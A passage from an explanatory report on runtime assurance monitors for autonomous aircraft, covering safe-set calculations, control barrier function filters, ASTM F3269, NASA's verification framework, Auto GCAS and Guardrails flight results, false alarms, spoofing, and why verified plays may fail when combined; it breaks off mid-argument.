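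*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes a version of this division of work in which engineers analyze several recovery controllers in advance and the system constructs the safe regions during operation. The evaluation started with the equations of motion, then used a more realistic simulator to find how far ahead the system must predict, and finished on a real platform whose main controller had learned by imitation.

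### Aircraft that cannot stop

Fixed-wing aircraft can't hover, so the three on the perimeter fly in a circle with a radius *r* of 250 meters.

Hobbs and colleagues work out the safe set for an aircraft whose only recovery is a constant left turn. Let *ψ* be its heading, measured counterclockwise from the direction that points straight away from the limit. The distance it needs is *r*(1 + sin *ψ*). If it can also turn right, it needs only the smaller of *r*(1 + sin *ψ*) and *r*(1 − sin *ψ*). Leaving delays aside, the distances are:

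| Direction of flight | Left turn only | Left or right turn |
|---|---|---|
| Straight at the limit | 250 meters | 250 meters |
| Parallel to the limit, which is on the left | 500 meters | 0 meters |
| Parallel to the limit, which is on the right | 0 meters | 0 meters |

In the earlier camera example for the perimeter play, the planner flew the aircraft 300 meters to one side of the fence. If the aircraft patrols clockwise inside the fence and must not cross it, the limit is on its left. A monitor that could only turn the aircraft left would then take over on every lap, even though the aircraft was in no danger.

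Adding maneuvers reduces such needless interventions but gives engineers more to verify. The US Air Force's system for keeping F-16 fighters from hitting the ground uses one maneuver, in which the aircraft rolls level and pulls up. A related system for avoiding other aircraft evaluates nine. Monitors with several maneuvers often wait until only one would still work, then use it.

### Filtering the command

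The monitors described so far either pass the play's command or replace it completely. This can cause rapid switching, in which the multirotor brakes briefly, passes the test, returns to the play, accelerates toward the fence and brakes again. Designers can prevent this by keeping the recovery controller in control until the vehicle meets a separate release condition, such as a steady hover, although the multirotor does not monitor its part of the fence while it hovers.

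A filter instead changes the command as little as possible. It solves a small optimization problem at every step, choosing the command closest to the play's that satisfies a safety condition. The usual condition comes from a control barrier function, a function *h* that is positive inside the safe set and zero on its boundary. The command must satisfy

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α(*h*),

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. A simple choice is α(*h*) = γ*h*, with γ a positive constant. The margin *h* can then shrink, but only at a rate proportional to what remains, so it never falls below zero. For *h* to count as a control barrier function, the vehicle must have at least one available command that meets the condition in every state of the safe set.

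For the multirotor, use *h* = *d* − *v*²/8 again, and let *u* be its acceleration toward the fence, which can range from −4 to 4 meters per second squared. Since *d* changes at a rate of −*v* and *v* at a rate of *u*,

d*h*/d*t* = −*v* − *vu*/4.

With γ = 0.5 per second, the condition becomes

*u* ≤ 2*h*/*v* − 4.

Full braking, *u* = −4, always satisfies this when *h* is zero or more, so *h* is a control barrier function. To allow for the half-second delay, the filter uses the predicted state half a second ahead. At a steady 20 meters per second, that state is 10 meters closer to the fence. Each row below is a separate case in which the multirotor approaches at that speed:

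| Distance now | Margin *h* at the predicted state | What a switch does | What the filter allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140 meters | 80 meters | Passes any command | Any command |
| 100 meters | 40 meters | Passes any command | Holding speed or braking |
| 80 meters | 20 meters | Passes any command | Braking at 2 m/s² or harder |
| 60 meters | 0 meters | Brakes at 4 m/s² | Braking at 4 m/s² |

A larger γ makes the filter intervene later and more abruptly. With γ = 1, it would allow any command until the multirotor was 100 meters away.

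The distance *d* alone would not work as the barrier function, because its rate of change is −*v*, which doesn't contain the command *u*. The condition would therefore give the same result for a good command as for a bad one. Testing only whether the vehicle has crossed the limit has the same flaw.

Filtering suits a patrol because it restricts only motion toward the fence. If the multirotor can brake in one direction while moving in another, it can keep flying along the fence and filming. The Robotarium, a robotics laboratory that outsiders use over the internet, uses such filters to prevent collisions, so its staff can run their code without verifying it first.

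A filter needs more computation and depends more on the mathematical model, because it must calculate how each command would change the margin. Hobbs and colleagues compared two switching methods and two filters in a simulation where the main controller always demanded full acceleration toward an obstacle. All four allowed similar regions of operation, but the filters intervened more gradually and were slightly more conservative.

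### What ASTM F3269 requires

F3269, a civil standard written with uncrewed aircraft in mind, distinguishes the bounds that the system must never cross from the threshold at which the monitor acts. For the multirotor, these are the fence and the line 60 meters before it. Entering the space between them is normal, and the recovery controller exists to deal with it. Crossing the fence counts as a failure of the whole runtime assurance system, even if the play caused the problem.

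Designers must account for every delay from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery. The multirotor's half second might consist of 0.1 seconds for the position reading, 0.1 seconds waiting for the next check, 0.05 seconds of computing and 0.25 seconds for the motors to respond. If a software update halved the rate of checking, the wait would grow by 0.1 seconds and the threshold would have to move back 2 meters.

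Designers must also calculate the system's coverage, the set of conditions in which both monitoring and recovery work. With *R*₁, *R*₂ and so on as the conditions that each recovery controller can handle, and *M*₁, *M*₂ and so on as those in which each monitor works, ASTM defines coverage as

(*R*₁ ∪ *R*₂ ∪ …) ∩ (*M*₁ ∪ *M*₂ ∪ …).

Suppose engineers have shown that the multirotor can brake in winds of up to 12 meters per second, and its monitor needs satellite positioning. The system then covers winds up to that speed in places with a satellite signal. The standard forbids use outside the calculated coverage, so the monitor can narrow a play's operating envelope. Taken literally, the formula would also count as covered conditions in which the only working monitor checks altitude and the only working recovery deals with the fence. Nagarajan and colleagues describe the intent more precisely,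 saying that the monitor must be able to trigger a recovery that suits the problem.

Other requirements deal with the handover. Exactly one source must control the output at any moment, switching must not cause a harmful jolt, and the system must detect failures in its own trusted parts. With several monitors, designers also need a rule for choosing between conflicting recommendations.

The standard does not specify how wide a margin must be or what rate of false alarms is acceptable. Designers work these out for each aircraft, so two compliant systems may offer very different protection. ASTM also advises against using runtime assurance to make up for a badly designed function.

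### What NASA proved about the switch

Slagel, White and colleagues (2024) at NASA's Langley Research Center turned the argument for switching into a computer-checked theorem in *A Formal Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance*. They model the vehicle as a hybrid system, which combines continuous motion with discrete decisions. Engineers can treat the untrusted controller as a black box and need to know only a few facts about it, such as its maximum acceleration.

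The theorem uses three statements about the vehicle's state. *S* is the safety property, *M* is the condition under which the monitor leaves the play in control, and *G* is what must be true for the recovery controller to succeed. The monitor checks *M* at intervals of at most τ seconds. Engineers have to prove that:

- at the start, *S* is true, and so is at least one of *M* and *G*
- while the play is in control, *S* stays true, and if *M* becomes false, *G* is true
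- from any state in which *G* is true, the recovery controller keeps *S* true for as long as it runs.

If they prove all three, the theorem guarantees that *S* always holds. For the multirotor, *S* means it has not crossed the fence, and *G* means *d* is at least *v*²/8. *M* must leave enough room for *G* to remain true until the next check. With checks every 0.1 seconds and no other delay, *M* requires *d* to be at least 52 meters at the top speed of 20 meters per second.

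One example is a vehicle that starts from rest and must stop before a wall, with equal limits on acceleration and braking. Proving that the monitor would stop it in time showed that there is a maximum time between checks. A multirotor that starts 100 meters from its boundary and accelerates at 4 meters per second squared reaches 20 meters per second after 50 meters, the last point at which it can still stop. It gets there in 5 seconds, so a monitor that checks less often than every 5 seconds could brake too late.

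Slagel, White and colleagues extend the framework in *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, also published in 2024. In one example, an aircraft follows another and must keep a minimum separation. Suppose both fly at between 15 and 20 meters per second, and the follower can brake at 4 meters per second squared. In the worst case, the gap shrinks by 2.5 meters during the half second between checks, then by 3.1 meters while the follower slows down. The monitor must therefore act while the gap is still 5.6 meters above the minimum. The condition printed in the paper gives only 2.6 meters, and this figure falls as checks become less frequent, when it should rise. This is presumably a misprint, so designers should take the condition from the proof files, which NASA has published.

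Another example keeps a fixed-wing aircraft inside a circular airspace. An untrusted controller flies it in an inner circle. In a ring around that circle, the recovery controller turns the aircraft left until it faces the center, then flies it there. The ring must be as wide as two turning radii plus the distance flown between checks. For the aircraft on the perimeter, with half a second between checks, that is about 510 meters. The framework's condition for the inner circle gives a minimum radius of 1,000 meters if the aircraft can fly at 25 meters per second in any direction. The whole airspace would therefore be slightly wider than the 3-kilometer-wide base. The proof is sound, but its bounds are simple and generous, so a small site may not have room for the airspace they require.

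The extended framework also lets the recovery controller return control to the play, but only when *M* is true again. The theorem shows that *S* still holds however often control switches between the two. A separate theorem shows that at least one possible run returns to normal operation, but not that every run does, so an aircraft could remain safe without ever resuming its patrol.

These proofs assume that the readings are accurate and the software matches the model. Slagel and colleagues say they do not address the many difficulties of deploying such a system in industry.

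### Which limits a monitor can enforce

A limit suits a monitor if trusted sensors can measure how close the vehicle is to it, if the monitor can predict a violation early enough, and if some maneuver reliably prevents it. Nagarajan and colleagues give flight time, altitude, speed and area of operation as examples. Several limits that matter to a play fit this description:

| Limit | What the monitor must predict | Recovery | Information it relies on |
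|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum altitude | Height lost before leveling off | Level off or climb | Height and a terrain map |
| Fence | Distance needed to stop or turn | Brake or turn | Position, speed and wind |
| Separation | How far the gap will shrink | Slow down or move aside | The other aircraft's position and speed |
| Fuel to return | Fuel needed to get home | Fly home | Fuel level, distance and wind |

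Testing only the current value is an easy mistake to make with fuel. Suppose an aircraft is 6 kilometers from home with five minutes of fuel left. At 25 meters per second in still air, it needs four minutes to get back. Against a wind of 10 meters per second, it needs 6 minutes 40 seconds and will not make it. A simulated flight home accounts for the wind, which an alert at a fixed fuel level ignores.

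The ten-minute limit for the perimeter is harder to enforce. For each point on the fence, a monitor could add the time since a camera last passed to the time the nearest aircraft needs to get there, and act before the total reaches ten minutes. But if only one aircraft is available, two points on opposite sides of the base might each pass this test even though the aircraft can't reach both in time. To predict that, the monitor would need to plan a route covering every point, which would make it nearly as complicated as the play. If only one aircraft is left and the wind is too strong for it to circle the fence in time, no recovery is possible and the monitor can only alert the operator.

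Researchers are starting to build monitors for goals like these. According to *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026), earlier work focused mainly on vehicle safety, such as avoiding collisions. The paper's framework checks whether a high-level command would still let a car reach its checkpoints, avoid restricted regions and stay within its remaining budget.

An instruction such as "search thoroughly" is even harder to monitor, because it includes no measurable quantity and no point at which the search counts as failed. A designer could replace it with limits on height, speed, image sharpness and the time since a camera last covered each patch of ground. A monitor can enforce these limits, but the camera software could still miss a person in plain view.

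That kind of error is especially hard to catch during operation. Fenn and colleagues discuss a method that makes a vision system safer by enlarging the box it draws around each detected object. The method can't help with an object the system missed, because there is no box to enlarge. A monitor could instead look for pictures unlike those the system was trained on, but many such monitors are themselves built with machine learning and need assurance of their own. The base would still have to send volunteers to hide along the fence and measure how often the camera software misses them.

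## How have runtime monitors performed, and what can they not guarantee?

The US Air Force's F-16 fighters have carried a runtime monitor, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), since 2014. It supervises a human pilot instead of a play, but it works on the same principle. Hobbs and colleagues recount a May 2016 incident over Arizona in which a student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The jet fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while his instructor shouted at him over the radio to recover. Auto GCAS rolled the wings level, pulled up, and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

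### Waiting until the last moment

Auto GCAS predicts the path the aircraft would take if it rolled level and pulled up at 5 g. It compares this path with a stored terrain map plus a safety buffer. If the path would enter the buffer, the system performs the maneuver, then returns control as soon as the aircraft is sure to clear the ground.

Its developers ranked preventing collisions third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering, because pilots can switch the system off and lose its protection. One pilot told researchers that a single false "fly-up", a recovery with no collision ahead, would probably lead pilots to switch it off.

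The developers therefore had to define a needless intervention. They measured "time available", the seconds left before a recovery would only just scrape the ground. In a 1995 study, pilots dived toward the ground at various angles and speeds and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. They then rated the timing, their anxiety and how aggressive the recovery was. From these results, the developers decided that an intervention with less than 1.5 seconds available would not be a nuisance, because an alert pilot would already have acted. In the Arizona dive, 1.5 seconds corresponded to more than 1,350 feet of height.

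Pilots can also switch from the normal mode to one for low flying, which has smaller buffers and gives less protection. According to *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (2025), an ideal intervention uses the strongest permitted command, and the lowest point of the resulting flight path just touches the edge of the buffer. The buffer must then cover every error in the map, the position reading and the predicted path.

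For a play, the equivalent rule would be that the monitor acts only after a correctly working play would have acted. Suppose the multirotor at the air base has a monitor that brakes 60 meters from the fence when it approaches at full speed, but the play normally starts braking at 55 meters. The monitor will intervene on every full-speed approach, even though the play would have stopped the multirotor in time. Someone has to compare the two distances before the first flight and again whenever either program changes.

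### What the count of saves shows

Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with 12 saves, involving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. The head of the company's Israeli division gave the same totals, but said "at least" 13 pilots, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). The article reported on December 2 that Israel will install the system on its own F-16s. The US Navy is also adopting it for its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week.

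Counting a save requires judging what would have happened without the software, and experts can disagree. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* describes three incidents involving the F-22, which has a simpler version of the system. The Air Force Safety Center counted all three as saves, but Lockheed Martin counted only one. In one of the disputed cases, the software sounded an alert and the pilot recovered the aircraft. In the other, the software took over during a steep dive toward the Pacific.

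The F-16 system's saves, however they are counted, do not give a success rate. Even if the system had faced exactly 12 fatal dives and stopped them all, its true success rate could still be as low as 78 percent by the same 95 percent rule that testers use for clean trials. The published count also leaves out dives that the system failed to stop and fly-ups that nobody needed. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, from the Air Force Research Laboratory, which helped develop the system, says the system can prevent 98 percent of the F-16 fatalities in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. Twelve saves cannot establish that figure so precisely, so it presumably comes from analysis or testing.

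A comparison of crash rates would be more informative. About a third of Air Force F-16s lacked the system in 2022, so analysts could compare ground collisions per flight hour for F-16s with and without it, allowing for differences in missions. The 2016 recovery is still strong evidence that a monitor with a simple maneuver can work in service. But pilots seldom dive at the ground by mistake, whereas a vehicle running a perimeter play may fly close to its limits all night.

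### A pilot who tried to break the limits

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues reported a much more direct test in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (March 2026). Their system, Guardrails, ran on the X-62A, a modified F-16, in 14 test scenarios over five flights at Edwards Air Force Base in September 2024. They believe this was the first use of a control barrier function on a full-scale fixed-wing aircraft.

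Guardrails simulates a backup maneuver, a 180-degree turn at constant altitude, and finds the smallest safety margin *h* along the way. It then mixes the pilot's command with the backup command:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command, where λ = e^(−β max(0, *h*)).

The constant β sets how early the system starts to take over. Far from a limit, λ is close to 0 and the pilot flies normally. At the edge of the safe set, λ is 1 and the system applies only the backup command. Suppose the pilot tries to roll toward a virtual fence at 20 degrees per second, and the backup maneuver calls for 10 degrees per second the other way. With λ at 0.5, the aircraft rolls toward the fence at 5 degrees per second. With λ at 0.75, it rolls away at 2.5. This mixing takes less computation than the optimizing filters described earlier, because the system does not have to calculate how each command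 would change the margin.

The pilot then deliberately attacked the limits:

| Limit | What the pilot did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Between 0.2 and 4 g | Pulled hard on the stick | The command stayed within the limit, but the measured force exceeded it by fractions of a g |
| Between 18,700 and 22,700 feet | Tried to fly through the ceiling, then the floor | The altitude stayed within limits |
| A virtual fence | Flew straight at it, then tried to roll toward it for about 25 seconds | The aircraft turned and flew alongside the fence |
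| Fence, floor and g limit together | Attacked them repeatedly for ten minutes | The fence and floor held, with slight g overshoots |

Singletary and colleagues report a 100 percent success rate. A strict tester might count the g-limit overshoots as a failure, since ASTM's standard treats any crossing of a bound as a failure of the whole runtime assurance system. The overshoots happened because Guardrails limited the commanded force and used a simple model of how the aircraft responds to commands. Setting the command limit a little lower or using a better model would easily fix this.

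Near the altitude limits, the aircraft also bounced gently up and down as control shifted between the pilot and the backup maneuver. A steeper change in λ would have reduced the bouncing, but the team wanted the pilot to keep some control. Designers of an uncrewed aircraft would have less reason to accept that compromise. Guardrails began to intervene rather far from the altitude floor, which would matter more at a small base than in the airspace over Edwards.

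### What the Guardrails flights left out

The published Guardrails results come only from flights with a person at the controls. *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the X-62A has since used infrared sensor data to guide itself into intercept positions against another jet. A pilot ordered to break the limits is probably a better test than ordinary flying, but software can issue commands that a pilot would not. The hazard analysis of the XQ-58A found that a neural network could rock that aircraft with growing force without breaking any individual limit.

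In theory, it hardly matters which agent the monitor supervises. The safety theorem does assume that the agent's commands vary continuously with the aircraft's state, and a play that switches abruptly to a new leg when the aircraft crosses a line would break this assumption. This gap can probably be fixed, because the play's share of the command shrinks to zero at the edge of the safe set.

Guardrails used a simplified model that treats the aircraft as a point and ignores wind. Ignoring wind matters much more for a small aircraft than for a fast jet. In still air, a perimeter aircraft heading straight at a limit needs 250 meters to turn away. A 10-meter-per-second tailwind pushes it toward the limit throughout the turn, increasing the distance it needs to about 427 meters. A monitor that ignored this wind would start the turn about 177 meters too late.

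The combined tests also show that obeying one limit can leave too little margin to obey another. In one test, Guardrails banked the aircraft to 75 degrees to stay clear of the fence. A level turn at that angle takes 1/cos 75°, or about 3.9 g, which leaves almost no margin for a climb under the 4 g limit.

*Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) explains that scripted flight tests supply data for improving a system but are not intended to prove that it meets strict safety requirements. It is fair to judge the Guardrails flights by the same standard. They show that the method works on a real aircraft with real delays, which simulations had not shown. Singletary and colleagues leave avoiding other aircraft to future work and suggest adding limits on pitch and angle of attack, because the jet lost speed rapidly in some tests.

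### Monitors that protect live tests

Test ranges needed runtime monitors before anyone was ready to trust them in service, because an autonomous aircraft may do something unexpected and the range must then keep it away from people and buildings. *Safe Testing of Autonomous Systems Performance* (Scheidt, Lutz and colleagues, 2015) describes the monitor in TACE, the APL tool that mixes real and simulated players.

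The monitor, the Watchdog, runs on board the vehicle. When it detects a violation of the range boundaries or the vehicle's operating limits, it commands the autopilot to correct it. The range safety officer can add or move no-go areas during the test. The Watchdog's responses come from a state machine, which lists conditions and the actions that follow from them. The state machine was written with software first developed for NASA spacecraft.

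As described, the Watchdog responds after the vehicle has broken a constraint, so the range must set each boundary well inside the real danger line. For a perimeter aircraft, the gap must be at least 250 meters, plus an allowance for wind and delay.

The Air Force first flew TACE on a small hand-launched drone. Over three days, the system redirected the drone to a safety area when it approached a virtual border, according to SAE's *Air Force tests fully autonomous UAS control system* (2018). Johns Hopkins APL says TACE will also provide the watchdog for Autonomy Prime, an Air Force program that evaluates companies' autonomy software quickly and at low cost.

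A monitor lets testers try plays that would otherwise be too risky to fly, but the results then apply to the play and monitor together. Suppose testers fly the perimeter play 300 times, the monitor intervenes in six of the flights, and no aircraft leaves its zone. These results put the rate of zone violations with the monitor below about 1 percent. Without it, as many as 2 percent of the flights might have ended in a violation. The 2 percent figure is the relevant one if the base later flies the play without the monitor or with a different one.

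### False alarms

A monitor that checks constantly will produce many false alarms even if its error rate is very low. Suppose a faulty reading triggers a false alarm once in a million checks, and the monitor checks ten times per second. An aircraft that flies eight hours a day would undergo 288,000 checks daily, and three such aircraft would together produce about six false alarms a week. If a real violation threatened only once a year, operators would see more than 300 false alarms for each real one and might switch the monitor off, as the F-16 pilots did.

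Designers can filter out isolated errors by requiring two alarms in a row. This delays the response by 0.1 seconds, in which the multirotor travels 2 meters at full speed, and it does not help when a bad reading lasts for several seconds. A more general solution is to make interventions less disruptive. Hobbs and colleagues contrast a fighter, for which an interruption can ruin the mission, with an elevator door that reopens when nobody is there. Several false alarms a night are tolerable if each makes the multirotor hover for five seconds, but even one may leave a gap in the patrol if it sends the aircraft home.

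Simulated faults will not show whether users find the alarm rate acceptable. To test this for the collision alert system TCAS and its successor ACAS Xa, ordinary airline pilots used each system in real operations before airliners adopted it. The base could run the same kind of trial with its guards.

### Wrong information

On December 11, 2023, an F-16C crashed near Kunsan Air Base in South Korea after its combined satellite and inertial navigation unit failed in bad weather. The pilot lost his primary flight and navigation instruments, according to Seventh Air Force's *Navigation system failure, severe weather, spatial disorientation lead to F-16C crash*. A runtime monitor that depends on such a unit can lose its inputs when the aircraft most needs protection.

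Auto GCAS must not start a recovery if one of its supporting systems has failed, because a wrong attitude reading could make it roll the aircraft upside down and pull into the ground. That rule makes sense when a pilot on board can still fly, but on an uncrewed vehicle it would leave the untrusted play in sole control. The designer therefore needs a fallback that works without the lost reading. For example, a multirotor that has lost its position could descend slowly, using a height sensor.

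Deception is harder to detect than a failure. The multirotor's input manager rejects any position that jumps by more than 2 meters between readings. An attacker who broadcasts false satellite signals could shift the position by 0.1 meters per reading. After a minute, the error would be 60 meters, as large as the distance at which the monitor brakes, and the input manager would not have rejected any of the readings.

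The remedy is a second position source that the attacker cannot shift in the same way, such as a radar at the base that tracks the multirotor. If the system reliably detects any disagreement larger than 15 meters, designers can move the braking threshold 15 meters farther from the fence, so that an undetected deception is no longer enough to cause a crossing. A detected deception may still force the multirotor to stop patrolling.

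### Limits with exceptions

The rule "do not hit the ground" needs exceptions because every aircraft has to land. Auto GCAS must not activate during a landing or aerial refueling, or when the aircraft is flying too slowly to pull up. Each exception creates a way to lose protection. For example, if the software wrongly classifies the aircraft as landing, it will not stop a dive.

A simpler limit needs less information but may not match the real danger well. The F-22's automatic ground collision avoidance system uses a minimum altitude that the pilot sets, while the F-16's uses a limit that varies with the terrain. A fixed minimum suits flights over the ocean, but over mountains it will be too low for the peaks or needlessly high for the valleys.

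Designers can manage this by monitoring only a few physical limits and making each exception depend on something the play can't set itself. For example, the monitor might let the multirotor descend only within 10 meters of its landing pad, as measured by a trusted sensor. Designers can also learn from activations in use. Auto GCAS records data about each one, so engineers can look for cases in which the rule was wrong.

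### Recoveries that endanger others

A recovery that is safe for one aircraft may put it in the path of another. If a monitor turns a perimeter aircraft back to keep it inside its zone, and the aircraft has a turning radius of 250 meters, the half turn moves it 500 meters to one side. The turn would cross the path of a teammate flying parallel 400 meters away on that side, creating a risk of collision.

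Height separation would solve this for three aircraft if every recovery stayed level, as the Guardrails turn does, but a pull-up changes the aircraft's height. A more general solution is to check all the dangers together before choosing a maneuver. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) describes an Air Force system that combines ground and air collision avoidance. Such a system still needs to know where the other aircraft are. A monitor that relies on radio reports would not detect a private plane that strays over the base without broadcasting its position.

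### An enemy who triggers the monitor

The F-16's record comes from avoiding terrain, so it provides little evidence about an opponent who moves to provoke a fly-up. The Guardrails pilot attacked the limits from the cockpit, which also differs from an outsider exploiting the monitor's response.

Suppose the multirotor's monitor stops it whenever another object comes too close, and keeps it hovering until the air has been clear for 20 seconds. An intruder could fly a cheap drone past it every 30 seconds, which would keep it hovering at least two-thirds of the time, while a partner cut the fence somewhere the multirotor couldn't see. Every intervention would still be correct, and the multirotor would never hit anything.

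A filter is harder to exploit in this way, because the multirotor can keep flying in other directions. The base can also treat a cluster of interventions as a warning and send guards to look. It could let the operator reduce the margins during an attack, as F-16 pilots can for low flying, but then the enemy has made the base give up some protection. Testers should give a team a few drones and a week to find the easiest way to stop the patrol, because a false alarm rate from quiet nights won't predict the result.

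### Checking the monitor itself

Engineers who rely on a monitor still have to find out how often it fails. Suppose it misses one violation in 50. If the play heads for the fence on one night in 100, the multirotor will cross it about once in 5,000 nights. If a software update makes the play head for the fence every night, the multirotor will cross it about once in 50 nights, even though the monitor has not changed. The play itself therefore still needs some assurance. The calculation assumes that the play and the monitor fail independently, but a strong gust could both push the multirotor toward the fence and make it need more room to stop.

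A monitor is easier to test than a play in one respect, because testers don't have to wait for a mistake. They can replace the play with software that deliberately heads for the limit, as the Guardrails pilot did. By the 3/*n* rule, 150 such attempts without a crossing would put the monitor's miss rate below about 2 percent for the conditions sampled. Proofs such as NASA's can cover the switching logic, which leaves braking, delays and sensor errors to be tested.

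### Safety is only part of the job

Scheidt and colleagues argue that testers should judge an autonomous system by its effect on the operator's objectives, rather than by whether it took a particular action. The monitor's log doesn't measure that effect. It could show a week without interventions whether the multirotor patrolled perfectly or never left its landing pad. It could also show frequent interventions even if the multirotor still filmed the entire fence.

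A monitor can therefore bound the harm a play does if its sensors and its model of the vehicle are accurate enough. Showing that the play guards the fence requires separate tests.

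## Do verified plays stay verified when combined?

Verified plays do not generally stay verified when combined. A proof about a play depends on assumptions about the starting state, the available aircraft and whatever else is happening. A second play can make those assumptions false, and then the proof, though still correct, no longer applies. Operators can combine plays by running them one after another, running them at the same time, or calling one that runs another inside it.

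### One play after another

An aircraft finishes a search with 20 percent of its battery left. Engineers have proved only that the search play leaves enough charge to fly home, and it has. The operator then calls a tracking play, which engineers have proved safe from any start with at least 30 percent. Neither proof covers tracking that starts at 20 percent. Each play could pass 300 tests without revealing this problem if testers recharge the battery before every run.

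A sequence of two plays is verified only if engineers have shown that the second play works from every state in which the first can end. That state includes each aircraft's battery level, height and speed, and the data it has stored about the fence and its teammates.

In *Correct-by-Construction Design of Contextual Robotic Missions Using Contracts*, Mallozzi and colleagues (2023) describe the same difficulty for robots in general. They split a mission into parts, each with its own controller, because a single controller for every situation can become too hard to compute. Ensuring that the whole mission is correct is then a separate problem, and their method ensures correct switching only under conditions defined in advance.

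Even a good match between the end of one play and the start of the next may not be enough if control switches back and forth quickly. Two controllers can each be stable, meaning that each brings errors back to zero on its own, and still make the errors grow when they alternate. Let *x* be an aircraft's sideways error and *y* its height error, both in meters. At each step, controller A changes (*x*, *y*) to (2*y*, 0), while controller B changes it to (0, 2*x*). Either one, running alone, removes any error within two steps. From (0, 1), for example, A gives (2, 0) and then (0, 0). If A and B take turns, the same small error develops like this:

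(0, 1) → (2, 0) → (0, 4) → (8, 0) → (0, 16)

After ten steps, the aircraft is 1,024 meters off because each controller leaves behind the kind of error that the other doubles. The numbers are artificial, but the mechanism is real. A rule that called A for height errors and B for sideways errors would produce this sequence. If each controller had to run for two steps before switching, the error would disappear.

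### Two limits at the same time

Suppose an aircraft follows another along a narrow corridor. One monitor keeps it at least 50 meters behind the leader. Another keeps it above its stall speed of 18 meters per second, below which the wings no longer hold it up. If the leader slows to 15 meters per second, the follower must eventually either come too close or drop below its stall speed. Starting from a gap of 80 meters, it has ten seconds before it must break one of the limits. Each additional 3 meters of starting gap delays this by only one second.

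Both monitors may classify the situation as safe until shortly before a limit is broken. If the follower can brake at 1 meter per second squared, slowing from 18 to 15 meters per second takes three seconds and closes the gap by 4.5 meters. The separation monitor therefore does not need to intervene until the gap is down to 54.5 meters. At 60 meters, the follower is in the safe set of each monitor, although it will break a limit in less than four seconds.

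The overlap of two safe sets is not always a safe set. Staying in one set may require one command while staying in the other requires a different one, and the vehicle can carry out only one. *Computing Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets* (2019) gives the same explanation for probabilistic safe sets.

The union of two safe sets, by contrast, is always safe, because a vehicle in the union is in at least one of the sets and can follow that set's command. *SafeSpace* (2026) uses this to merge several certified regions under one controller. Merging helps when the regions come from different ways of respecting the same limits, such as braking before the fence or turning away from it, but not when an aircraft must respect two limits at once.

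*Compositions of Multiple Control Barrier Functions Under Input Constraints* (Breeden and Panagou, 2022) gives an example that applies to a corner of the base's fence. The multirotor flies at 20 meters per second straight into a right-angled corner, midway between the two sides. If it can brake at 4 meters per second squared and accelerate sideways at the same rate simultaneously, then, ignoring delays, it can avoid either side alone by braking and swerving away as late as 25 meters from the corner. If each side has its own monitor, neither has to intervene before that point. Swerving away from one side takes the multirotor toward the other, and braking in a straight line needs 50 meters, so from 25 meters it would reach the corner at about 14 meters per second.

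When a monitor filters commands by solving an optimization problem, such a conflict leaves the problem with no solution. *Composing Control Barrier Functions for Complex Safety Specifications* (2023) points out that this can happen even when each condition has a solution on its own. Someone therefore has to decide what the aircraft does when the monitor returns no command.

Breeden and Panagou say the most common approach is to assume that the conditions act independently, for instance because they concern different motions with separate controls, or because only one applies at a time. When that assumption is true, the separate guarantees combine. According to *Compatibility of Multiple Control Barrier Functions for Constrained Nonlinear Systems* (2025), early methods merged several conditions into one without checking whether they were compatible, and later results covered special cases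 such as linear systems. *Combinatorial Control Barrier Functions* (2025) still lists compatibility where conditions overlap as future work.

*Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) comes close to what a perimeter aircraft needs. It proves that a controller can keep an aircraft inside a geofence while avoiding collisions, and demonstrates this in a detailed simulation. But it leaves the handling of limits on the aircraft's commands to future work. The conflict in the fence corner arises only because of these limits, since a multirotor with unlimited braking could always stop.

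### Why ranking the functions is not enough

A common way to settle a conflict between functions is to rank them and obey the highest. *Runtime Resolution of Feature Interactions through Adaptive Requirement Weakening* (Chu, Shedden and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the drawback with a drone that carries a donated organ between hospitals. One function plans the fastest delivery, and another sends the drone to the nearest land when its battery falls below 10 percent. If turbulence drains the battery early, the battery function commands a landing while the delivery function keeps directing the drone to the hospital. If landing ranks higher, the drone survives but the organ may not arrive in time.

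In the corridor, the aircraft stalls if separation is ranked first and gets too close to the leader if speed is ranked first. Chu and colleagues instead propose relaxing one or both requirements as little as possible, and they tried this on four drone functions in simulation. A ranking is still useful when one limit matters more than the other. It makes the choice predictable, but the lower-ranked requirement is no longer guaranteed when the two conflict.

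### One play inside another

The perimeter play might call a smaller play that circles a suspicious object for three minutes. Engineers have proved that this inspection play keeps the aircraft in its zone and returns it to where it left the fence. But the perimeter play's proof assumed uninterrupted laps, and a single inspection raises a lone aircraft's lap time in still air from 480 seconds to 660. This breaks the ten-minute guarantee even though the inspection went as planned.

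A time limit on inspections would help, but the right limit depends on the outer play's circumstances. A fixed two-minute limit would be acceptable on a calm night but too long in a steady wind of 10 meters per second, when a lone aircraft has only 52 seconds to spare on each lap.

### Plays on different vehicles

Suppose two aircraft converge, each running an avoidance play that holds its course. Each play has a proof that the aircraft will stay apart, assuming the other aircraft gives way. Neither gives way, and they collide. Both proofs are still correct, because each play's contract guarantees separation only when its assumption is true.

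Matching the assumptions to the guarantees does not necessarily remove the problem. Say that aircraft 1 guarantees to stay in the northern half of the base as long as aircraft 2 stays in the southern half, and aircraft 2 guarantees the reverse. Let *N* mean that aircraft 1 stays north, and *S* that aircraft 2 stays south. The two contracts are

*S* ⇒ *N* and *N* ⇒ *S*.

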